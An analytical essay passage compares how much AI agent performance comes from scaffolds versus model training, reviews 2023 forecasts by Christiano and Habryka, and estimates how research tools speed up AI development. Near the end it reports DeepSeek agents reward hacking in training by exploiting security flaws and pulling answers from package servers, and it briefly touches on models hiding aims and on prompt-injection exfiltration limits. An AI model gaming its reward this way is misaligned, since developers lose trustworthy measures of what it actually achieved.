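Leaderboards are missing many combinations of model and scaffold, but a planned experiment can test them all. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, so he could not choose a favourable hypothesis afterwards. Each agent had three attempts at 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones.

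The first of the three scaffolds was ReAct. In the second, the model acted in turn as a planner that broke up the task, an actor that carried it out and a rater that decided whether the answer was good enough. The third had the model write a complete plan, then started it afresh to execute the plan. Starace expected the scaffold to matter less for more capable models, since they should need less help.

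The opposite happened among Anthropic's models on the harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 per cent correctly with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, the largest difference in the study. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across the three scaffolds, so the benefit did not simply rise or fall with capability. Writing the plan in advance gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its highest score on the harder questions, 86.0 per cent, but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 its lowest, 22.5 per cent.

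The 28-point difference leaves out the many runs with Anthropic's models that stopped because of a fault in the company's service, mostly in the two scaffolds with a planning step. If those runs count as failures, the difference shrinks to 14 points. Excluding them seems fairer, since the fault had nothing to do with the agent's ability, but the interrupted questions may have been harder than the rest. ReAct's lower score is also partly a result of its tools, which differed from those of the other scaffolds and included a web browser in place of a search tool.

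Starace's published accuracies allow the same calculation as for AARRI-Bench. The results for the harder questions show how easily the answer moves.

| Results included | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, all five models | 89 | 4 | 7 |
| All runs, without Haiku | 75 | 17 | 8 |
| Completed runs, all five models | 72 | 14 | 14 |
| Completed runs, without Haiku | 20 | 56 | 24 |
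| Completed runs, without Haiku or ReAct | 56 | 7 | 37 |

The shares of variance explained by the model and the scaffold depend on which models and scaffolds are included. From the same experiment, a critic of scaffolding could correctly report 89 per cent for the model and 4 for the scaffold, and a builder of scaffolds could correctly report 20 and 56. The critic's result includes Haiku, which was much weaker than the other models and so makes the choice of model look decisive. The builder's result depends on including ReAct, which had different tools. The last row compares the two scaffolds that had the same tools. The average difference between them is small, but which one works better depends heavily on the model.

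To limit costs, Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which let them think at length before answering. A scaffold with a planning step may therefore have supplied some of what the models would normally do themselves, in which case the effects would be smaller in ordinary use, so builders should be cautious about the 28 points. Critics should be equally cautious about assuming that better models will make scaffolds irrelevant, because Starace registered that prediction and his results went against it.

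The problem also affects measurements of AI progress over time. Starace says that METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds to two of the models it tested and less effort on the others. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. Some of the apparent progress between models could therefore reflect how much work went into their scaffolds.

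### When the product changes both parts

People who choose between commercial research agents usually change the model and the scaffold together. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on five machine-learning papers from 2025 conferences. It kept each paper's data, scoring code and baseline methods but removed the new method the paper proposed. The agent had to invent its own method, run the experiments and try to beat the baselines. Scores are fractions of the original paper's result, so 1 means the agent matched it.

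OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 0.621, while Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.240. Garikaparthi and colleagues report these results as a test of sensitivity to the scaffold. They took care to give both products the same conditions, but the difference could come from the model, the scaffold, or how well each model suits its own developer's scaffold. The last possibility is serious because developers can train a model inside the scaffold they sell with it. Running both models in a third party's scaffold, and in each other's where possible, would help separate these explanations.

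Most of the gap comes from three of the five tasks, where Claude Code produced no valid result for the main part, which counts as zero. On a task about training a model on new categories without making it forget old ones, Claude Code scored 0.985 and Codex scored 0.979. The averages therefore reflect reliability more than the quality of the best research. The table also gives only one result per product for each task.

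Garikaparthi and colleagues learned more about the scaffold by changing their own agent while keeping GPT-5 as the model. The original agent averaged 0.394 over three runs per task. When they added a tool for running several experiments at once, which should help a competent researcher, the average fell to 0.132. The tool gave the model another way to fail. On one task, the agent started three jobs, saw that their logs were empty and cancelled all of them after 52 minutes.

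They also told the agent the central idea of the missing method, without code or settings. The average rose to 0.533, but the agent still did not beat the baselines. In a reinforcement-learning task, it described the idea correctly, but the generator it built for artificial training data never produced any. The agent failed at the engineering even though it had been given the idea, which critics often consider the hard part of research.

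### Gains that stay in one field

None of these experiments measures whether a scaffold improves performance in only one field. AARRI-Bench and ResearchGym consist of AI research tasks, so any improvement on them is an improvement in the kind of work that builders of differential tools want to avoid speeding up. GAIA tests a general assistant. Ríos-García and colleagues covered eight domains, but used two scaffolds designed to be general.

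The Holistic Agent Leaderboard comes closest, because it contains specialist scaffolds, but their results come mostly from the benchmarks they were built for, so it cannot show whether they lose their advantage elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues warn that these scaffolds may be overfitted, meaning that they would do badly on anything but their own benchmark. That would be a defect for someone comparing the general quality of agents, but it is what the builder of a differential tool would want. Gundlach and colleagues add, however, that many of the "specialist" scaffolds are quite general in design. One of them, made for scientific data analysis, has the agent debug its own code. It made every model they compared both cheaper to run and more accurate, and there is no obvious reason why debugging should help only with science.

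An experiment to measure confinement would need at least two models, both a plain and a specialist scaffold, and tasks in two fields. These invented scores show what the result might look like for a scaffold designed for clinical reviews.

| Agent | Reviews of clinical trials | Reviews of machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, plain scaffold | 50 | 50 |
| Older model, clinical scaffold | 65 | 53 |
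| Newer model, plain scaffold | 70 | 70 |
| Newer model, clinical scaffold | 78 | 71 |

On average, the newer model adds about 18 points and the clinical scaffold about 7. A variance analysis would attribute roughly seven times as much variance to the model as to the scaffold, and critics could correctly say that most of the performance comes from the model. But the scaffold would still be a differential tool, because it helps clinical reviews more than machine-learning reviews with either model. It adds 15 points to clinical reviews and 3 to machine-learning reviews with the older model, and 8 and 1 with the newer one, so its contribution to clinical reviews nearly halves when the model improves.

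If the scaffold had instead added 10 points in both fields, it would have accounted for more of the variance but would not have been differential. The builders' claim depends on the interaction between the scaffold and the field. An average across benchmarks hides that interaction, and it cannot be calculated for a specialist scaffold that runs on only one benchmark. Even a complete experiment would need a common unit, such as the hours of expert work that the agent saves in each field, because ten points on a medical benchmark may represent much more or much less work than ten points on a machine-learning one.

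## What happens when the research loop is trained into the model

Experiments that swap models and scaffolds treat the two as separate parts, but a developer that owns the weights can merge them by training the model to plan searches, judge what it finds and decide when to stop. The developer can then sell the model with very little software around it. In 2023 Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher on Ought's board, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much developers would gain by doing this.

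### Two forecasts from 2023

Christiano was writing at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), which tested language-model agents. Some people feared that publishing the results would speed up AI. He argued in part that such agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because their component models do tasks people can understand and exchange messages people can read. He thought that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer "the more we are relying on LM agents (rather than larger LMs)".

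One reason was that an agent built this way pursues a goal through steps that people would rate highly, so the model's guess about what people want shapes every step. Another was that a good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and Christiano thought weaker models were less likely to behave well in training while hiding other aims. This was close to Ought's case for supervised steps, applied to AI in general. But he advised against speeding up agents as a way to make AI safer. Although he guessed that the net effect was positive, he thought better agents would also draw investment into AI, and he saw much more effective ways to improve safety.

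In the comments he predicted that "end-to-end optimization will make at most marginal differences in efficacy". He thought the effect would probably be smaller than that of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had turned pretrained models into assistants. He also offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgements, its step-by-step reasoning and its use of tools would keep widening.

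Habryka thought developers would reach language-model agents soonest through "more end-to-end training on complicated environments". He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, since the results would be hard to audit. He said he knew of no fair test in which handing parts of a task to sub-processes beat a good prompt. Another participant pointed to Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose makers had shown that the parts of its scaffold mattered, and argued that training is so expensive that someone will usually get a scaffold working first. Habryka suspected that this applied to people without access to the weights. He thought OpenAI would rely on reinforcement learning and perhaps add a simpler scaffold that would "not really be that important to the overall performance".

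If Christiano's forecast was right, a company building a research tool on a fixed model could stay ahead by dividing research into better steps. Its discoveries would have "at best marginal relevance" for systems trained end to end, so its work would mostly benefit the safer design. If Habryka's was right, the company's lead would last until a large developer trained a model on the same kind of task.

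### Post-training and scaffolding on one pretrained model

In March 2024 METR published an early measurement of how much post-training and scaffolding each contribute to an agent's capability. It used the same pretrained model, GPT-4, throughout and changed first the post-training and then the scaffold. The test had 195 fairly easy tasks, such as programming puzzles, repairs to a faulty server and questions from GAIA.

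| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Simple loop with a command line and Python | 5 ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | The same simple loop | 30 ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a choice among eight proposed actions at each step | 38 ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 inside the most elaborate scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold added eight points, which could be due to chance. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the simple loop.

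The study probably understates what a scaffold can do for a model that has only been pretrained, because METR spent just a day or two on prompts for it. The last row also includes some training, because METR chose among the eight proposed actions using a version of GPT-4 that it had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. These results are for a 2023 model, and later scaffolds have added far more than eight points to later models, as the AI co-mathematician and the ARC-AGI-3 result show.

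The result did not settle the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka either. Christiano had used ordinary post-training as his benchmark for a large effect, but he doubted the value of the next step, training a model on the outcomes of long tasks.

### How a deep research agent learns to search

OpenAI trained the research loop into the model in the product that gave deep research its name. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an AI-written summary of a talk by the team's leader, the agent began as a scaffold, a demonstration that Fulford and two colleagues made by prompting existing models. Once the company supported the project, they trained a version of its o3 model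 to do the work.

This kind of training needs questions that are hard to answer but easy to check, such as the one about the chemist who studied in Lyon and later wrote about beekeeping. The model attempts the question several times from the beginning, each time searching, opening pages, hitting dead ends and finally giving a name. A program compares that name with the stored answer. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a search agent on about 6,100 questions, an exact match earns a reward of 1 and a properly formatted answer earns an extra 0.1.

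The developer then has to turn the rewards into changes in the weights. One common method, which the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes for a recent model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and there are $G$ attempts, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

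Suppose two of eight sessions find the chemist and all eight format the answer properly. The two successful sessions each get a reward of 1.1, the other six get 0.1, and the average is 0.35. The advantages are therefore 0.75 and −0.25. Training makes the model's choices in the two successful sessions more likely and its choices in the other six less likely. If all eight sessions succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the developer needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

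Because nobody judges the individual searches, a pointless search in a successful session gets the same credit as the one that found the list of prize-winners. Only training on many questions separates useful searches from pointless ones. Ought objected to training on outcomes for this reason.

OpenAI also trained on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that another reasoning model graded the responses against a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. Ought had thought that outcomes would be hard to collect for this sort of work. Grading against a rubric supplies an outcome immediately, but it rewards what the grading model can recognise, which may not include whether the report's conclusions are true.

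The scaffold in the finished product is thin. It gives the model a browser and an offline Python environment, and it enforces a few fixed limits. For example, the model can't construct arbitrary web addresses, which makes it harder for hidden instructions on a web page to make it send out a user's data. A second model summarises the reasoning for the user. The order of the research steps is, in Fulford's words, "all driven by the model itself".

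Fulford said this in an interview with her colleague Josh Tobin, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents the other way, with people laying out a graph of operations and language models making some of the decisions. He found this quick to prototype but fragile, because the designers couldn't anticipate every situation. The models were also making decisions nobody had trained them to make. Fulford still recommended human-written structure for predictable workflows, which would include a systematic review with a published protocol, and Tobin recommended it for hard rules such as keeping a model out of a particular database.

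The trained skill proved useful beyond the work OpenAI had in mind. Fulford said she was most surprised by how many people used the product for coding, for example to find the latest documentation for a software package. OpenAI also trained other models in this skill. Inference by Sequoia quotes her as saying that o3 is good at searching because OpenAI trained it with "the same tools and browsing datasets" her team had developed.

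### The first reproductions

At launch, OpenAI's deep research answered 67.4 per cent of GAIA questions correctly on the first attempt, against 63.6 per cent for the previous best entry. When OpenAI ran it 64 times on each question and took the most common answer, the score rose to 72.6 per cent. Voting therefore added 5.2 percentage points without changing the model's weights, more than the product's 3.8-point lead over the previous best entry. GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, so OpenAI blocked several websites during the test.

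Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, gave a team 24 hours to reproduce OpenAI's Deep Research. The team's scaffold scored 55 per cent on GAIA with OpenAI's o1 as the fixed model. Magentic-One, an earlier scaffold from Microsoft, had scored 46 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*. That article reports that Hugging Face relied on open models, but the team's own announcement names o1. The 12-point gap between the team's score and Deep Research's can't all be due to training on browsing tasks, because o1 was older than o3 and the team's browser tools still needed work.

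Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory reproduced the training as well. Its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training that starts from a small Qwen model that had only been pretrained. Before post-training, the developers added a stage now called *mid-training*, in which the model continues to predict text, but much of that text records agents at work. The second half of this stage used sessions of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The developers mixed in some ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities. The resulting model scored 43.4 on BrowseComp, close to the 49.7 that VentureBeat's *The DeepSeek moment for AI agents is here* gives for o3. Other teams have since published recipes for training search agents, including *Glasseek* (2026).

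### From a scaffold's transcripts to a model's weights

A scaffold can record the question, the model's reasoning, each tool call and each reply from every run. If a developer trains a model on these transcripts, the weights $\theta$ change, and the model becomes more likely to work the same way without the scaffold.

Lan and colleagues built SearchSwarm, the delegation scaffold, partly to produce training data. They ran models inside it on questions from two public collections and recorded the runs. They kept a main agent's transcript only if its final answer was correct, and discarded transcripts with repeated tool calls or invented sources. In some runs they gave a strong main agent a weaker subagent, so that the main agent would have to plan more carefully and check the reports it received.

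They then trained Tongyi DeepResearch to predict the words that the models had written in these transcripts, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(j)} \mid \tau_{<t},\, a_t^{(<j)}\right)$$

Here $a_t^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th token the model wrote at step $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is the transcript before that step. Web pages and subagents' reports appear only in $\tau_{<t}$, so the new model learns when to search and how to brief a subagent without learning to reproduce the pages.

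Training raised the model's BrowseComp score from 43.4 to 68.1. When Lan and colleagues took the delegation tool away and tested on 200 of the questions, the trained model scored 52.0 and the original Tongyi model 43.5. Roughly a third of the gain was therefore in the weights and didn't require delegation, while the other two thirds appeared only when the model could delegate. The split is approximate because the two comparisons used different sets of questions. Some of the gain probably also came from other models, which must have written the training transcripts because the original Tongyi model never delegated.

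The training questions all had short answers, but the skill carried over to long, open-ended ones, where the model's average across four tests rose from 50.0 to 64.2. Its score rose from 46.2 to 52.8 on HealthBench, which covers medical questions, and from 46.5 to 79.2 on a test of questions about scientific literature. A Qwen model with no previous deep-search training reached 66.5 on the 200 BrowseComp questions after training on the same transcripts. This should discourage builders who hope to keep a way of working inside one product, because anyone with the transcripts can train it into another model.

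Developers of general-purpose models use similar data. *MidTool* (2026) notes that the team behind GLM, a family of Chinese models, includes agent data in mid-training. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a small model mid-trained on such data did more than 6 per cent better overall on agent tasks than the same model without that stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared kinds of data for coding agents. Data that included records of agents at work produced much larger gains than ordinary software-engineering data alone, and the benefit appeared in every scaffold the researchers tried. Each comparison was run only once, so small differences may be noise.

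DeepSeek creates training tasks from records of how its products are used. Employees and outside partners use its latest model in their daily work and can choose to send back records and feedback. DeepSeek builds imitations of the tools that appear in the records, recreates situations where the model failed, and trains on them. For coding, it selects sessions that were very complex or went badly. A partner whose tool often fails may contribute as much as one whose tool works well, because the task is the valuable part of the record. DeepSeek used no new training algorithm for this model, and it attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks.

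### One model in eight scaffolds

Training inside one scaffold could leave a model dependent on it. To check for this, DeepSeek ran the finished V4.1-Flash in eight configurations from six families of coding scaffold, keeping the weights, settings and tasks the same. DeepSWE consists of software-engineering problems, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
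|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | 65.5 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek concludes that the new model's abilities transfer well between scaffolds. On DeepSWE, its scores with the best and worst scaffolds are 8.7 points apart, while its best score is nearly 20 points above the 54.4 scored by the previous model, V4-Flash. The scaffold matters almost as much as the new model on Terminal-Bench, where scores differ by 6.5 points between scaffolds and the new model's best is only 7.9 points above V4-Flash's 82.7.

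DeepSeek had trained the model in many of these scaffolds, including several versions of Claude Code, as well as OpenCode, Pi and all three modes of its own scaffold. It also merged weights from separate runs to combine what each had learned. Codex and mini-SWE are not among the scaffolds named in the training results. The model's score with Codex was the lowest on one test and second lowest on the other, but it did very well with mini-SWE, perhaps because mini-SWE resembles DeepSeek's Minimal mode. These tests therefore show that a developer can train a model to work in many scaffolds, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar one.

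The two simplest scaffolds did best on both tests. Claude Opus 4.7 had also done best in a minimal scaffold on AARRI-Bench. Once a model has learned the loop, extra instructions and tools can get in its way. This fits Habryka's forecast of simpler scaffolds. But all of this evidence concerns programming, where a program can check the result, and the pattern might differ for a literature review with a fixed protocol.

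### How the forecasts have fared

Habryka correctly predicted that developers would train agents on complete tasks. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all do so, and OpenAI moved from a prompted demonstration to a trained model almost exactly as he had expected. Christiano's guess that such training would make only a marginal difference now looks wrong, but it is hard to measure by how much. DeepSeek's scores keep rising as reinforcement learning continues, but its new model also started from a larger and better pretrained model. SearchSwarm's gain came from imitating successful sessions rather than from reinforcement learning. A fair test would run one model in one scaffold before and after reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and compare the gain with that from ordinary post-training.

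Habryka's other claim, that scaffolds would matter little, has held up less well. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of professional research reports, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general agent model, scored 11.7 points higher when LangChain's Open Deep Research replaced the benchmark's own scaffold. With that scaffold, it also beat OpenAI's o3 version of deep research. This doesn't show that scaffolding matters more than training, because the test had only 24 cases and V4 Flash is a much newer model than o3.

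Delegation still helps after training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to lead a team of copies of itself, rewarding good results, communication and fast parallel work. On ProgramBench, a demanding programming test, the team met the standard in 30.0 per cent of runs after eight hours, compared with 20.4 per cent for a single agent. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. The team and the single agent had the same amount of time but not the same amount of computation, so the team may have done better partly because it used more computation.

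Christiano's bet on widening gaps has some support. DeepSeek reports that tools raised V4-Flash's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects, from 37.8 to 51.5, and V4.1-Flash's from 39.1 to 63.9. The benefit of tools therefore grew from about 14 points to about 25, though the scores without tools cover only questions without images. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 scored much higher than either DeepSeek model, and tools added only about 7 points. So the gap has not widened for every model, and where it has, the cause may be the training in tool use that Habryka predicted.

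They also disagreed about whether models would keep reasoning in words that people can read. Habryka predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful and that models would do more of their reasoning internally. In later replies under the same post, another participant cited research showing that models are poor at chaining several facts together without writing anything down. Habryka answered that models already solve most questions without visible reasoning and need it only for the hardest. Research agents mostly work on hard questions, so their written record still contains much of the reasoning, though OpenAI shows users only a summary.

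Christiano expected that agents could become about as useful as people before any serious *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. This forecast has held up less well. DeepSeek reports that its agents frequently attempted reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some obtained answers through the servers that supply software packages. Christiano had reasoned that an agent guided by steps that people approve of needs no measurable goal, but developers gave their agents measurable goals, so his premise failed too. This does not undermine his broader claim that comprehensible agents are safer than larger models of equal ability. It may even support that claim, since the reward hacking arose in the kind of training he wanted to rely on less.

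For builders of research tools, the most important of Christiano's assumptions was that progress in decomposition would hardly help systems trained end to end. SearchSwarm's transcripts contradict it. Christiano himself had said in the same discussion that the obvious approach was to improve performance through decomposition and then "distill the result back into the model". He preferred to do this by rewarding good steps, whereas Lan and colleagues copied steps that they chose mainly by whether the final answer was right. Builders who never change a model's weights can therefore still help shape the next model's weights, if their transcripts reach a developer or if they publish a scaffold that others can use to generate their own transcripts.

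## How a research tool can speed up AI in general

A research tool can speed up AI even if its transcripts never reach a model developer. AI researchers can use it, and others can copy its design. Its revenue can fund training, and its success can attract more investment in AI. Builders of small tools often argue that their contribution is negligible beside what the large laboratories spend, which is a good answer to worries about money but a weaker one to worries about use and copying.

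### AI researchers as users

Suppose a tool makes a share $f$ of AI researchers' working time $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to take one hour now takes $(1-f)+f/s$ hours, so the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the work that a tool doesn't touch limits the overall speed-up. If the tool affects a fraction $f$ of the total research time, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-f)$. Suppose, for illustration, that literature search takes 5 per cent of the time. A tool that halves it speeds up research by a factor of about 1.03, and even instant search would give only 1.05. An agent that halves the time spent on 40 per cent of the work gives 1.25, or 1.67 if it does that work instantly.

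The tool's design largely determines $f$ and $s$, and its popularity determines how many AI researchers get the speed-up. A tool that searches only clinical trials has an $f$ close to zero for AI research, however many people use it. An agent that writes and debugs code for experiments has a large $f$ in almost any AI laboratory.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the constraint. Anthropic staff estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a low-confidence guess that the effect was equivalent to everyone working 1.55 times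 as fast. An eightfold rise in code is compatible with a speedup of about 1.5. If writing code took 40 per cent of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, while the rest of the work took as long as before, the engineer would work 1.54 times as fast overall.

The formula leaves out several things, most importantly computing power. A researcher who has twice as many ideas may still have to wait for processors to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. It also shows that if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in an input raises total research effort by about 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. If labour's share is one third, the agent that makes researchers 1.25 times as fast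 raises research effort by only about 8 per cent, and the literature tool raises it by less than 1 per cent. If new ideas are worthless without more computing power to test them, the gain is close to zero.

The formula also ignores that people do more of a task when it becomes easier, which makes its estimate too low. A researcher who used to read ten papers before an experiment might have an agent screen three hundred and avoid a dead end. But the formula compares the tool with having no tool, which makes the estimate too high. An engineer at a frontier laboratory who lost access to a small company's agent would switch to the laboratory's own, so the small company contributes only the difference between the two.

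Usage data would help, but the companies that sell research tools don't appear to publish the share of their users who work on AI. The closest figures are for general models. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44 per cent of traffic through Anthropic's programming interface and 36 per cent on its Claude.ai website, but most programming isn't AI research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents. So even agents that could help many fields are adopted faster in some than in others.

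The share of users who work on AI could also be misleading, because a tool used mostly in other fields can still reach many AI researchers. If a tool had 200,000 users, of whom 1 per cent worked on AI, and the world had 10,000 AI researchers, a fifth of them would use it. The tool's effect on AI progress depends on how many AI researchers use it and what they would use otherwise. Neither can be inferred from the builder's budget, so comparing that budget with a laboratory's spending doesn't show that the effect is small.

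### Research loops that work on AI

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released a research agent called autoresearch. It contains about 630 lines of code that train a small language model on one graphics processor. A person writes the instructions in a text file. The agent edits the training code, trains a model for exactly five minutes and checks the model's validation loss, or error on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and tries another. In his announcement, which Garry's List reproduces, Karpathy gives the goal as "the fastest research progress indefinitely and without any of your own involvement".

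*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to nanochat, the larger project that autoresearch is based on. The changes lowered the validation loss without slowing training.

The scaffold is little more than a loop and a score. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that a swarm of agents can apply the same method to any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. The loop is therefore general, but not every field has such a measure. Training a language model produces a score every five minutes, while a review of iron supplements produces no comparable score. A builder who publishes a loop like this for science in general will probably help AI development sooner than it helps most other sciences.

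However, five-minute runs favour changes that help small models early in training, and some of the most important changes may show their benefit only in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining algorithms raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of frontier models.

The large laboratories run agents on a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI's research intern, which works under human direction, is part of the same effort. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures that the company plans to keep publishing, including its R&D Automation Index. The index rates Anthropic's research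 and engineering work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The model "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

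The index is a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index measures how much of the work the model leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 per cent had taken people's time before and now took none, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.35, but part of that 26 per cent may be work that nobody would have done without agents. The index also cannot separate the contribution of Anthropic's models from that of their scaffolds.

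In one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute it used for AI-driven research and development. By that measure, the agents' work was about twice as concentrated on safety as the company's research overall. But about 88 per cent of the agents' compute went to other research, so agents can favour safety in relative terms while mostly speeding up other work. One week is a small sample, and compute is a rough measure because some safety research takes many hours of thought but little compute.

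Better evidence on speed came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main measurement: benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain.

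Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, so research can speed up a great deal while people remain in charge. However, outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The benchmarks also cover tasks that are easy to verify, so they may overstate the improvement.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

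If better AI speeds up AI research, a small push might grow into a large one. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this would happen without limit. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In simplified form, their condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

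Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent ($1/6.5 \approx 0.15$).

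To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had not clearly shown that models of the older generation helped engineers at all. If AI's help had since grown to the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported, each point would have added about 9 per cent ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). The three terms would then multiply to about 0.56, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

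They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Redwood's 1.55 in its place, each point adds less than 3 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the later points probably added more than the earlier ones. After the paper came out, METR found that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace, which suggests that the feedback has strengthened. The finding doesn't show that the condition now holds, because Anthropic did not keep its staff and computing power constant.

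The same model gives a rough estimate of what one tool could do. As long as the product stays below 1, a permanent rise in research effort puts algorithms only a limited amount ahead of where they would otherwise be, because further improvements get harder to find. Feedback multiplies that lead by $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3. The table applies this to the two illustrative tools. It assumes that every AI researcher uses the tool, that none had anything like it before, that labour counts for a third of research effort and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

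| Tool | Speed-up of researchers' work | Lead without feedback | Lead with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves literature search (5% of the work) | 1.03 | 3 days | 6 days |
| Halves 40% of the work | 1.25 | 25 days | 8 weeks |

If only one AI researcher in ten used the second tool, its lead with feedback would shrink to about six days. Both tools are invented, and the calculation is as uncertain as the model behind it, but it suggests that a literature tool barely matters even if everyone uses it, while a good general agent could matter if many people do. The multiplier also depends on when the tool appears. If the product of the three terms rose to 0.9, feedback would multiply the same push by ten, so a contribution that was negligible in 2025 might matter later.

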